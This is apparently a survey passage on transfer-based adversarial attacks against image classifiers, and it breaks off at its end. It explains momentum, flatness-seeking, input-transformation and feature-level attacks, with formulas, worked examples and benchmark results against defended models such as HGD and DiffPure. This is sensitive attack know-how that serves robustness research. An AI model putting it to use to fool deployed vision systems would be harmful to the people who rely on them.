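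*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) compares MI-FGSM with NI-FGSM, which adds a look-ahead step. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, looking ahead raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%. It barely changed success against adversarially trained networks, where one rate went from 13.1% to 13.5% and another from 6.2% to 6.0%. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on all three adversarially trained targets.

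### Gradients from nearby images

Momentum and the look-ahead both use gradients from the path that the image takes. Wang and He also sample the surroundings of that path. Their variance tuning adds random noise to the current image $N$ times, computes a gradient at each noisy copy, and records how far the average differs from the gradient at the image itself:

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f_s(x_t + r_i), y) - \nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)$$

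At the next step the attack adds this correction to the new gradient before normalising:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y) + v_t}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y) + v_t\|_1}$$

"Variance" is a loose name, since $v$ is a difference between two gradients. Suppose a pixel value's gradient was +0.4 at the previous image and averaged −0.2 over neighbouring images. The correction is then −0.6. If the gradient at the current image is +0.3, the corrected gradient is −0.3, which has the same sign as the neighbourhood average. If the correction were computed at the current image instead, the two single-point gradients would cancel and leave exactly the neighbourhood average. Variance tuning is therefore close to attacking a smoothed copy of the surrogate's loss.

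Variance tuning normally uses 20 noisy copies, with noise of up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 levels per pixel value. This adds 20 gradients to each step, so ten steps take 210 gradients instead of 10. In the original tests, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM raised success from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception-v4 and from 35.7% to 60.2% on a 101-layer ResNet. On the hardest adversarially trained target, success rose from 6.2% to 17.5%. These gains are much larger than Nesterov's, but they require 21 times as many gradients.

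### Attacks that seek flat maxima

Three later attacks aim explicitly for a flat maximum.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, set up a contest between two perturbations. One tries to fool the surrogate, and the other, $n$, tries to undo the damage:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(f_s(x'+n), y)$$

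The RAP attack takes ten small steps downhill from the current image to find the nearby point with the lowest loss, at an offset $n$. It then updates the image using the gradient at that point, where the attack is weakest. A sharp peak is a poor solution because adding $n$ easily lowers the loss. The size of $n$ is usually limited to 16/255, the same limit as the adversarial perturbation.

RAP takes a lot of computation, about 3,400 gradients per image in Qin and colleagues' setup. They run 400 steps and start the inner search at step 100, because searching for flatness seemed wasteful before the image reliably fooled the surrogate.

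*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* replaces the search for the worst point with a penalty on the slope. Its attack, PGN (penalising gradient norm), maximises

$$L(f_s(x'), y) - \lambda \, \|\nabla_x L(f_s(x'), y)\|_2$$

at random points $x'$ near the current image. An exact gradient of the penalty would need the loss's second derivatives. PGN approximates them by comparing the gradient at $x'$ with the gradient a small step downhill. After some algebra, the update direction is just a weighted average of those two gradients, and the standard setting weights them equally. The attack samples 20 points per step, up to 48 levels away from the current image on each pixel value, and computes two gradients at each. Ten steps take 400 gradients.

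The same paper tests flatness fairly directly. Adding a slope penalty raised average success on seven targets by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated attacks. But the penalty also brings in gradient information from a random neighbour, and variance tuning had already shown that such information helps without any penalty.

The third attack, MEF (maximin expected flatness), combines a worst-case search with averaging. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, introduced an early form and later revised and renamed it. The revised objective is

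$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\|c-x'\|_\infty \le \gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{\|u-c\|_\infty \le \xi} \, L(f_s(u), y)$$

MEF looks for an image whose worst nearby patch still has a high average loss. RAP scores a neighbourhood by its worst point, which can be a fluke, while a plain average can be high even if one patch has a low loss. MEF draws 20 random points within 32 levels of the current image, shifts each by 2.4 levels, and averages the gradients at the shifted points. It reuses gradients from earlier steps to choose the shifts, so it needs only one new gradient per point, or 200 over ten steps.

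MEF clearly works, but the rationale for it is less convincing. The objective calls for shifts that lower the loss. Qiu and colleagues first step against each point's previous gradient, then report that another direction transfers better: the previous gradient minus the one before it, which is not obviously a descent direction. They also tried solving the inner problem of finding these shifts with one to four real descent steps, on 100 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. This reached 84% to 90% success after 100 steps, while the recycled gradients reached 90% to 98% within ten. If MEF worked by finding the shifts that lower the loss most, the more careful search should have helped.

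Newer attacks refine the definition of flatness. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tries to avoid regions whose apparent flatness misleads the attack. *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) also penalises low-loss points along the route to the solution. Both papers report better transfer than earlier attacks.

### The current comparison

The original papers used different networks, images and step counts, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran all the attacks on the common ImageNet test, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in per cent. The average covers all thirteen models, including the surrogate, and the gradient counts follow from each attack's original settings.

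| Attack | Gradients per image | VGG-16 | ViT | HGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 38.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 66.5 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 40.0 |
| Variance tuning with MI-FGSM | 210 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 47.5 | 52.7 |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 87.8 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 53.6 |
| PGN | 400 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| MEF | 200 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 77.5 |

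The benchmark's lead author also worked on variance tuning and PGN, but MEF, which ranks first among attacks of this kind, is from another group.

An attack's gain depends heavily on the target. Nesterov's look-ahead adds 8.6 points on VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, but only 0.9 on the vision transformer ViT. Compared with NI-FGSM, variance tuning adds less than 8.6 points on VGG-16 but doubles the success rate on ViT. RAP scores 17 points higher than variance tuning on VGG-16, but 8 points lower on ViT and 21 points lower on the defended target HGD. RAP explicitly optimizes for flatness and uses far more computation, so its poor performance on the less similar targets casts some doubt on the idea that flatness alone drives transfer.

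Ten attacks that Wang and colleagues list after variance tuning have a lower average than its 52.7%. They include:

- AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), which adapt the step size or the momentum as the attack runs.
- DTA (41.2%), which takes small trial steps to find a better direction.
- IE-FGSM (43.1%), which averages the current gradient with one computed a step ahead.
- GNP (43.6%), which penalises the slope at the current image.
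- GI-FGSM (44.7%), which builds up momentum with a few large steps before the attack proper.
- MIG (47.9%), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one integrated along a path to the image.

Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign of unfair comparisons, since a new attack can look good if its designers leave a strong rival out of their tests. The complaint is partly right. Some of these attacks compute only one or two gradients per step, so losing to an attack that computes 21 does not make them bad attacks. But AI-FGTM also loses to MI-FGSM, which needs the same amount of computation.

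GNP uses the same kind of slope penalty as PGN, but only at the current image, and averages 43.6% against PGN's 70.6%. An attack called GRA, which averages gradients over random neighbours and damps pixel values whose gradient keeps changing sign, reaches 67.9% without any slope penalty. Most of PGN's advantage therefore probably comes from sampling a wide neighbourhood, and the explicit penalty seems to add little. Flatness could still be the cause, because averaging gradients over a neighbourhood also favours broad peaks over narrow ones.

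### Convergence and transfer

Wang and colleagues also conclude that attacks that converge faster transfer better. The idea goes back to Lin and colleagues, who compared NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM using 4 to 16 steps and found that NI-FGSM needed fewer steps to reach the same success on other networks. But in that experiment they measured success on the target networks, whereas convergence refers to how quickly an attack maximises the loss on the surrogate.

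The benchmark's figures give the claim little support. Wang and colleagues cite AI-FGTM as evidence because it is based on Adam, an optimiser popular for its fast convergence, yet it averages two points less than MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM, which its designers built to fix I-FGSM's failure to converge, roughly ties with NI-FGSM. Eight attacks fool the surrogate on 100% of images within ten steps, but none of them averages more than 54.7% overall. Six iterative attacks fail to fool the surrogate on more than 1% of images, and five of those average between 65.2% and 70.6%. Success after ten steps is a crude measure of convergence, but the attacks that do better on it generally have lower averages, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

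RAP is a clearer counterexample. Qin and colleagues found that adding it to an existing attack slowed convergence and slightly lowered success on the targets in the early steps, but the attack transferred much better by the end. MEF's recycled gradients, however, were both faster and better than a careful inner search. Faster convergence seems to help in some pairs of closely related attacks, but this is not a general rule.

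Steadiness, the usual explanation for momentum, has a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues measured the cosine between gradients at successive steps for four flatness-seeking attacks on ResNet-50, and their main comparison gives each attack's success on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Cosine between successive gradients | Success on Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.10 | 70.2 |
| PGN | 0.25 | 86.3 |
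| FEM | 0.38 | 89.4 |
| TPA | 0.88 | 60.5 |

Of the four attacks compared, the steadiest transferred worst. Qiu and colleagues argue that very unsteady attacks jump between unhelpful extremes, while very steady ones settle too early on a mediocre solution. Four attacks are too few to establish that explanation, but they show that steadiness alone isn't enough for good transfer.

The gap between the update rules that need little computation may also be temporary. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added the same random image changes, such as noise, resizing and shifting, to MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and a variant that looks ahead along the previous gradient. It tested ten surrogates against one another, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The targets' average accuracy on the altered images was effectively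 tied, at 42.46%, 42.45% and 42.42% respectively. The random changes may not fully explain the tie, because if looking ahead mainly saves steps, running 100 steps could also have erased its advantage.

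## Experiments on transforming the image

The random resizing, shifting and noise that Li and colleagues added to every update rule can also serve as attacks on their own. Attacks of this kind keep an existing update rule, usually MI-FGSM, but compute the surrogate's gradient on altered copies of the image. The attacker uses these copies only to choose the next step, so the target receives the original photograph plus a perturbation.

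### Why altered copies act like extra models

Suppose a transformation $T$ halves an image's brightness, and the surrogate still labels most darkened images correctly. Then "darken, then classify" is itself a fairly accurate classifier, $f'(x) = f_s(T(x))$, and the attacker gets it without training anything. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation. With $N$ transformations, the attacker replaces the single gradient in the update rule with an average:

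$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f_s(T_k(x_t)), y)$$

Each term takes one forward and one backward pass. The attacker applies the transformation $T$ to the image, computes the gradient with respect to the transformed pixels, and backpropagates it through $T$ to the original pixels. If $T$ shifts the image three pixels to the right, the last step shifts the gradient three pixels to the left.

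Lin and colleagues require the transformation to be "loss-preserving", meaning that it leaves the surrogate's loss about the same. If it left the loss exactly the same for every possible image, the gradients would also be the same, and averaging them would change nothing. A useful transformation keeps the label the same but changes the pixel details that the surrogate's score depends on.

For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +0.2, +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2 on four copies of the image, and for another it is +0.9, −0.7, −0.6 and +0.3. The averages are +0.2 and −0.025. If the first copy is the unaltered image, an ordinary attack would give the second pixel value more weight. But the effect of that value depends on how the image is transformed, so after averaging it adds almost nothing to the momentum.

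However, the extra models all share the surrogate's weights, so if the target relies on a feature that the surrogate never learned, no transformation will supply it.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, introduced the first attack of this kind, DI (diverse inputs). At each step it does the following:

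1. With probability 0.5, it leaves the image alone and computes the gradient as usual.
2. Otherwise, it enlarges the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels.
3. It pads the result with black pixels to a width of 330, placing the image at random within the frame.
4. It computes the gradient on the padded image and carries it back to the original pixels.

DI makes one copy of the image per step, so ten steps still take ten gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised success on Inception-v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%. Against one adversarially trained network, success rose only from 4.7% to 7.0%. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding produced the attacks that transferred best. When they attacked several networks at once, raising the probability of a transformation increased success on the unseen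 network and lowered it on the surrogates.

Adding DI to the winning attack from the 2017 contest raised its average success from 66.4% to 73.0%. This understates the gain in transfer, because three of the six models in the average were among the attack's own eight surrogates. On the other three, the contest's top defences, the average rose from about 36% to 51%. The largest gain was against the second-placed defence, which resizes and pads images at random, as DI does, so the attack was in effect optimised against it. But success also rose from 46.6% to 64.4% against the third-placed defence, which uses different transformations such as rotation and JPEG compression, so this overlap can't be the whole explanation.

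Xie and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an altered image that is still misclassified after small transformations lies in a wider misclassified region, which is more likely to overlap with another network's. This explanation is close to the argument for flat maxima.

### Shifted copies and smoothed gradients

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, chose shifts as their transformation because a shortcut avoids most of the computation. Let $T_{ij}$ move an image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other. Their attack, TI, aims to maximise a weighted sum of losses over all shifts of up to $k$ pixels:

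$$\sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, L(f_s(T_{ij}(x')), y)$$

With $k = 7$ there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, so an exact attack would need 225 gradients per step. By the chain rule, each copy contributes the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same amount:

$$\nabla_x L(f_s(T_{ij}(x)), y) = T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_z L(f_s(z), y)\big|_{z = T_{ij}(x)}\right)$$

The shortcut assumes that the gradient at the shifted image is about the same, pixel position by pixel position, as the gradient at the unshifted one. The attacker then needs only one gradient, and the sum becomes

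$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x), y)\big) = W * \nabla_x L(f_s(x), y)$$

The attack convolves the gradient with a grid of weights $W$, called the kernel, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Each step then needs one gradient instead of 225. Suppose three neighbouring entries in a row are 3, −1 and 2, and the kernel weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle entry becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack now raises that pixel along with its neighbours. Across the image, the perturbation forms smooth patches instead of fine grain.

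Dong and colleagues justify the approximation by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which label an object much the same way wherever it appears. They shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels and found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly. But the approximation is about gradients, and invariance of the loss implies something different about them. If shifting an image never changed its loss, the gradient would shift with the object, and shifting the gradient back would give the ordinary gradient, with no smoothing.

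The formula is better justified if the image stays still and only the perturbation moves. The smoothed gradient is then exactly the right direction for the first step towards a perturbation that has to work at all these offsets. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that ordinary perturbations often have poor translation invariance for a given image and model. Li and colleagues found that actually shifting the input works better than smoothing the gradient.

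The smoothing worked against the defences of the time. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a 15 × 15 kernel, adding TI to MI-FGSM raised the success rate against HGD from 6.9% to 25.7%. Against standard networks, Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel and mostly saw smaller gains, such as from 47.1% to 52.4% on Inception-v4.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TI looks poor on standard models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fools the vision transformer ViT on 15.3% of images, compared with 14.5% for plain MI-FGSM and 27.5% for DI. On Swin, another transformer, TI's rate is 19.0% and MI-FGSM's is 28.1%. TI does better than DI against the defended target DiffPure, where it fools the model on 32.3% of images, compared with 19.9% for DI.

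This is probably because the perturbation is coarse. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model, which destroys fine patterns more easily than broad patches. Standard models respond to fine patterns, so smoothing them away somewhat weakens the attack against them. An older patch-wise attack, which spreads part of each pixel's change over the surrounding pixels, shows a similar pattern, with 20.6% on Swin and 38.3% on DiffPure.

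TI isn't better against every defence that cleans the image. Against HGD, TI scores 25.4% and DI scores 42.0%. Kernel size may also matter, since Dong and colleagues used different kernels for standard and defended models, while the benchmark tests one set of altered images on all models.

### Darker copies and mixed images

Lin and colleagues introduced the scale-invariant attack (SI) alongside NI-FGSM, which uses Nesterov's look-ahead. SI changes the image's brightness rather than its size. At each step, it divides all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the gradients on the five resulting copies, so a ten-step attack computes 50 gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding SI to NI-FGSM raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%, and on the hardest adversarially trained target from 6.4% to 17.4%.

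Lin and colleagues do not know why networks tolerate such large changes in brightness. They suggest that batch normalisation may be responsible, because it rescales the signals inside a network.

Admix (2021) adds a faint copy of a photograph from another class to the image, so a picture of a dog might contain a weak trace of a bus. This resembles mixing images during training, except that the attacker keeps the original label. Admix also includes SI's brightness copies. The usual setting uses three added photographs and five brightness levels for each, which makes 15 copies per step and 150 gradients over ten steps.

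In the 2026 benchmark, SI fools ViT on 24.5% of images, DI on 27.5%, and Admix on 32.5%. DI needs a fifth of SI's computation and a fifteenth of Admix's. Part of Admix's lead over DI probably comes from averaging more copies. DEM, which resembles DI but averages gradients over several resized copies per step, reaches 48.2%. DI also outperformed some of its successors in re-tests under equal settings.

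### Frequencies, blocks and warps

Resizing, shifting and darkening change the whole image in the same way, while later attacks vary its parts separately. SSM (the spectrum simulation method, also called SSA) varies spatial frequencies. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. SSM adds random noise, multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor and converts the result back into pixels. Two models may rely on different frequencies, so changing the mixture can imitate other models with little computation. SSM fools ViT on 50.7% of images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines frequency changes with spatial ones.

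Two other attacks cut the image into blocks. SIA (the structure invariant attack) applies a different random transformation to each block but keeps the blocks in place. BSR (block shuffle and rotation) rotates and rearranges the blocks. BSR does slightly better on ViT (54.3% against 50.0%), so keeping the layout intact doesn't seem essential. A convolutional surrogate may tolerate jumbled blocks because it relies heavily on local texture and parts, which survive inside each block. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) resizes the blocks instead and averages the loss over several such views.

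SSM, SIA and BSR usually average the gradients from 20 random copies of the image per step, or 200 gradients over ten steps. Averaging reduces the noise in the individual gradients.

DeCoWA (the deformation-constrained warping attack) warps the image elastically, within limits that keep the object recognisable. It fools ViT on 59.8% of images and VGG-16 on 98.7%, but its own surrogate on only 92.6%. Warping evidently makes the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate, although the surrogate and VGG-16 are both convolutional networks.

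### Learned and random combinations

With so many transformations available, an attacker might try to learn which to use. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that the best choice changes from one step to the next. Its attack, L2T, gives each operation on a list a probability. At each step it:

1. draws $L$ sequences of $K$ operations, according to those probabilities;
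2. applies each sequence to the current image and computes a gradient on the result;
3. updates the image with the combined gradients;
4. adjusts the probabilities in favour of operations that should make the attack stronger.

This takes at least $L$ gradients per step. L2T reaches 63.2% on ViT in the 2026 benchmark, but it needs a lot of memory. In tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, 2025), the batch size was limited to 2 for L2T, compared with 32 for most other attacks on the same graphics card.

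Guo and colleagues' own attack, OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation), has no learned choice. At each step it computes one gradient on the unaltered image and then draws $N_e$ random noise patterns. For each pattern it draws $N_p$ random operators and computes a gradient on every combination. An operator is a chain of one to four basic transformations, including DI's resizing and SI's brightness changes. The noise can reach three times the perturbation budget, or 48 levels per pixel value. Over $T$ steps the cost is

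$$T \times (N_p N_e + 1)$$

gradients. With the default of five patterns and five operators, ten steps take 260. The largest setting, with 30 of each, takes 9,010.

Using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the target, Guo and colleagues compared OPS with four transformation attacks at their original settings:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | 200 | 41.1 |
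| SIA | 200 | 42.5 |
| L2T | depends on $L$ | 51.6 |
| DeCoWA | depends on settings | 56.1 |
| OPS, default | 260 | 58.7 |
| OPS, 10 patterns and 10 operators | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| OPS, 30 patterns and 30 operators | 9,010 | 76.3 |

At the default setting, OPS beats DeCoWA by only 2.6 points. Most of its lead comes from computing more gradients, and the benefit levels off at around 20 patterns and 20 operators. OPS still beats L2T although it involves no learning, which suggests that variety matters more than a careful choice of transformation. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DI and DEM do better than OPS at low running times. They explain that a small random sample of operators often leaves out DI's resizing, which is more effective than most of the others.

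The theory behind OPS is less persuasive than the results. It defines the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses. The surrogate and the target are both accurate, so they count as neighbours, and OPS imitates the target by sampling models near the surrogate. But two models can have the same average loss while making completely different mistakes. By this measure, a robust model can be close to an ordinary one even though perturbations transfer poorly between them.

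*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) combines OPS with a different update rule, under which the scaling of each pixel's step can only shrink as the attack runs.

### Results on the common ImageNet test

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks the same way they tested the update rules, usually with MI-FGSM as the base. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column averages them over the same thirteen models.

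| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| DI | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 49.6 |
| TI | 97.8 | 57.9 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| SI | 100.0 | 70.2 | 24.5 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 79.9 | 32.5 | 20.7 | 56.6 |
| SSM | 98.0 | 88.8 | 50.7 | 35.0 | 68.7 |
| SIA | 99.4 | 94.3 | 50.0 | 27.8 | 71.1 |
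| BSR | 99.0 | 96.8 | 54.3 | 32.4 | 74.0 |
| DeCoWA | 92.6 | 98.7 | 59.8 | 41.3 | 74.4 |
| L2T | 99.5 | 95.1 | 63.2 | 42.1 | 76.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

The benchmark's lead author also worked on Admix, SIA and BSR, but the top three attacks come from other groups.

Five attacks score above 94% on VGG-16, so it no longer separates the best ones. ViT still does, with OPS fooling it on 90.6% of images, 27 points more than L2T. This lead is far larger than the one Guo and colleagues measured at their default setting, and 90.6% is also higher than their best result for OPS, 76.3%. Different surrogates and images may explain some of the gap, but the number of gradients could also explain much of it. Wang and colleagues give each attack's settings only in their code, so readers can't tell from the table how much of OPS's lead comes from extra computation.

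Wang and colleagues conclude that transforming the image often works better than changing the update rule. This holds for many pairs of attacks, but MEF, the best update rule, averages 77.5% and beats every transformation attack in the table except OPS. The two approaches also overlap, since MEF averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and OPS adds noise before each transformation.

### How far a transformation may go

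If a transformation changes the image too little, the attacker gets the same gradient again. Changing it too much produces an image that the surrogate can't label, whose gradient has little to do with the object. Cross-entropy makes these unrecognisable copies especially harmful early in the attack, because its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. A copy that the surrogate labels correctly with 90% confidence contributes 0.1, while an unrecognisable copy with 1% on the correct label contributes 0.99, so the useless copy can have much more weight when the gradients are averaged.

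Lin and colleagues tested how much they could change an image's brightness without disturbing the loss. They multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2, and the average loss stayed stable up to about 1.3. SI's darkest copy uses a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the range they tested.

When Li and colleagues combined transformations, they found signs that changing the image too much weakens the attack. Their best combination used one altered copy per step and included deleting random patches of the perturbation. Adding SI raised the targets' average accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12%, and adding Admix, which includes SI, raised it to 44.11%. They suggest that the combined changes took the image outside the range the surrogate was trained on. The differences are small, and Li and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each combination, so milder versions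 of SI and Admix might have helped.

OPS seems to contradict this, since it chains up to four operations, adds heavy noise and still transfers best. The number of copies may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used one copy per step, so a single unrecognisable image could determine the whole step. By default, OPS averages 26 gradients, including one from the unaltered image, and about half of its chains contain only one or two operations, so a few unrecognisable copies matter less.

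DeCoWA's results show that success on the surrogate is a poor guide to the limit on how strongly to transform images. A more direct check is to transform the unperturbed photographs and count how many the surrogate still labels correctly. An attacker can do this without querying the target.

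## Experiments on attacking internal features

The attacks described so far raise the surrogate's cross-entropy loss, which depends only on its final scores. Feature-level attacks usually keep MI-FGSM as the update rule but calculate the loss from values inside the network.

### What a middle layer computes

An attacker can split a network at any layer and write it as $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The first part, $h$, turns the image into features, and the second, $g$, turns the features into logits. In a convolutional network, the features form a stack of grids, and each value, or activation, measures how strongly one pattern appears at one place in the image. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, middle layers to textures and parts of objects, and the last layers to combinations that separate the classes.

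Two networks may weigh a dog's ears and nose differently in their final scores, but both probably need to detect ears and noses. A perturbation that hides those features from one network may therefore hide them from the other. This explanation is mostly an assumption, because the papers that introduced these attacks use the transfer itself as evidence that the networks share features.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) give a second reason in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. The budget limits how much each pixel value can change but does not directly limit how much the features change. Two perturbations of the same size in pixel values can have very different effects on a middle layer, so an attacker can look for a larger effect without making the perturbation more visible.

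### Enlarging a change that another attack began

Huang and colleagues' attack, ILA (the intermediate-level attack), starts from an image $x'$ that an ordinary attack has already altered. That image shows roughly which way the features should move. ILA then does the following:

1. It computes the guide, $v = h(x') - h(x)$, which is the feature change that the first attack caused.
2. It goes back to the original image and starts a new perturbation.
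3. At each step, it changes the pixels to increase the dot product of the guide and the new feature change:

$$\max_{\|x''-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; v \cdot \big(h(x'') - h(x)\big)$$

The dot product grows if the new change becomes larger or points more closely along the guide. Suppose a layer has two features and the guide is (2, 1). A change of (4, 2) points exactly along the guide and scores 10. A change of (3, 5) ranks higher under ILA because it scores 11, even though it points in a noticeably different direction.

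On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of an ordinary attack with ten steps of that attack followed by ten of ILA. With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, replacing the last ten steps of I-FGSM with ILA lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, from 58.6% to 35.8%. With MI-FGSM, a stronger attack, the same change lowered accuracy only from 45.1% to 37.7%. On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding ILA to the random-resizing attack DI lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7%.

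*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) also reports that larger changes in a middle layer generally transfer better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that ILA is less effective because its feature change deviates from the guide. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, that change had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide, and smaller changes that pointed exactly along the guide raised the target's loss more. The target had the same early layers as the surrogate, so the comparison is clean, but the attack is much easier than a real transfer attack.

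Their own attack, ILPD (intermediate-level perturbation decay), needs no separate guide. It dilutes the feature change before passing it to the rest of the surrogate:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(h(x') - h(x))\big),\, y\Big)$$

If the original features are (2, 3), the altered ones are (6, 1) and γ is 10, the rest of the surrogate receives (2.4, 2.8), which is a tenth of the way from the original features to the altered ones. The attacker therefore has to find a feature change that raises the loss even at a tenth of its size. The finished image then produces the whole change, which does not necessarily do ten times the damage because $g$ is not linear. Li and colleagues keep $1/\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

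They also explain the gain through gradient alignment. After a few steps of I-FGSM, the surrogate may give the correct label almost no probability while the target still predicts it. The two cross-entropy gradients are then computed from different prediction errors and become less aligned. Dilution keeps the surrogate's prediction less wrong, and so closer to the target's. On ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, ILPD's gradients were better aligned than I-FGSM's after the first 20 steps, and its success rate was four percentage points higher after 100 steps. On ImageNet, ILPD beat the best earlier attacks in their comparison by an average of 10.07 points.

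### Weighting the features by importance

ILA takes its direction from an earlier attack. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, instead estimate how much each feature supports the correct label. Their attack, FIA, calculates a weight for every feature before it changes the image:

1. It makes 30 copies of the original image and sets a random 30% of the pixels in each to zero (10% for attacks on defended targets).
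2. On each copy, it computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the features.
3. It adds up the 30 gradients and divides the total by its length to get the weights $w$.
4. It runs ten steps of MI-FGSM to lower the weighted sum of the features:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_j w_j \, h_j(x')$$

Wang, Guo and colleagues expect the gradients for surrogate-specific features to cancel out, as in the attacks that average over transformed images.

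Here is an invented layer with three features and three masked copies of a dog photograph:

| Feature | Gradient, copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +0.885 |
| Fine pixel pattern | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.147 |
| Cat-like texture | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.442 |

Dividing (1.8, 0.3, −0.9) by its length, about 2.03, gives the weights. An attack that used only the first copy would target the fine pattern first, but after averaging, the ear has six times the weight of the fine pattern.

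If the original activations are 2, 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.77. If the attack weakens the ear feature to 1 and strengthens the cat-like texture to 2, the sum falls to 0.44. The attacker can't set these activations directly, so each step uses the gradient of the weighted sum to adjust the pixels, keeping the changes within the usual budget.

Weighting the features seems to matter more than the choice to attack them. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM, an earlier attack that enlarges the feature change without weighting it, fooled VGG-16 on 38.5% of images, compared with 38.6% for MI-FGSM and 71.4% for FIA. Wang, Guo and colleagues also compared distorting features without weights, with weights from the unmasked image, and with weights averaged over masked copies. The averaged weights were clearly the most effective.

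### Neuron attribution

A gradient shows the effect of a small change, which can understate a feature's importance. If the network is already certain of the label, weakening one feature slightly may hardly change its output, even if removing the feature altogether would. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, deal with this by following the image from black to full brightness and adding up each feature's contribution on the way. Let $F$ be the network's output and α the brightness. The attribution of feature $j$ is

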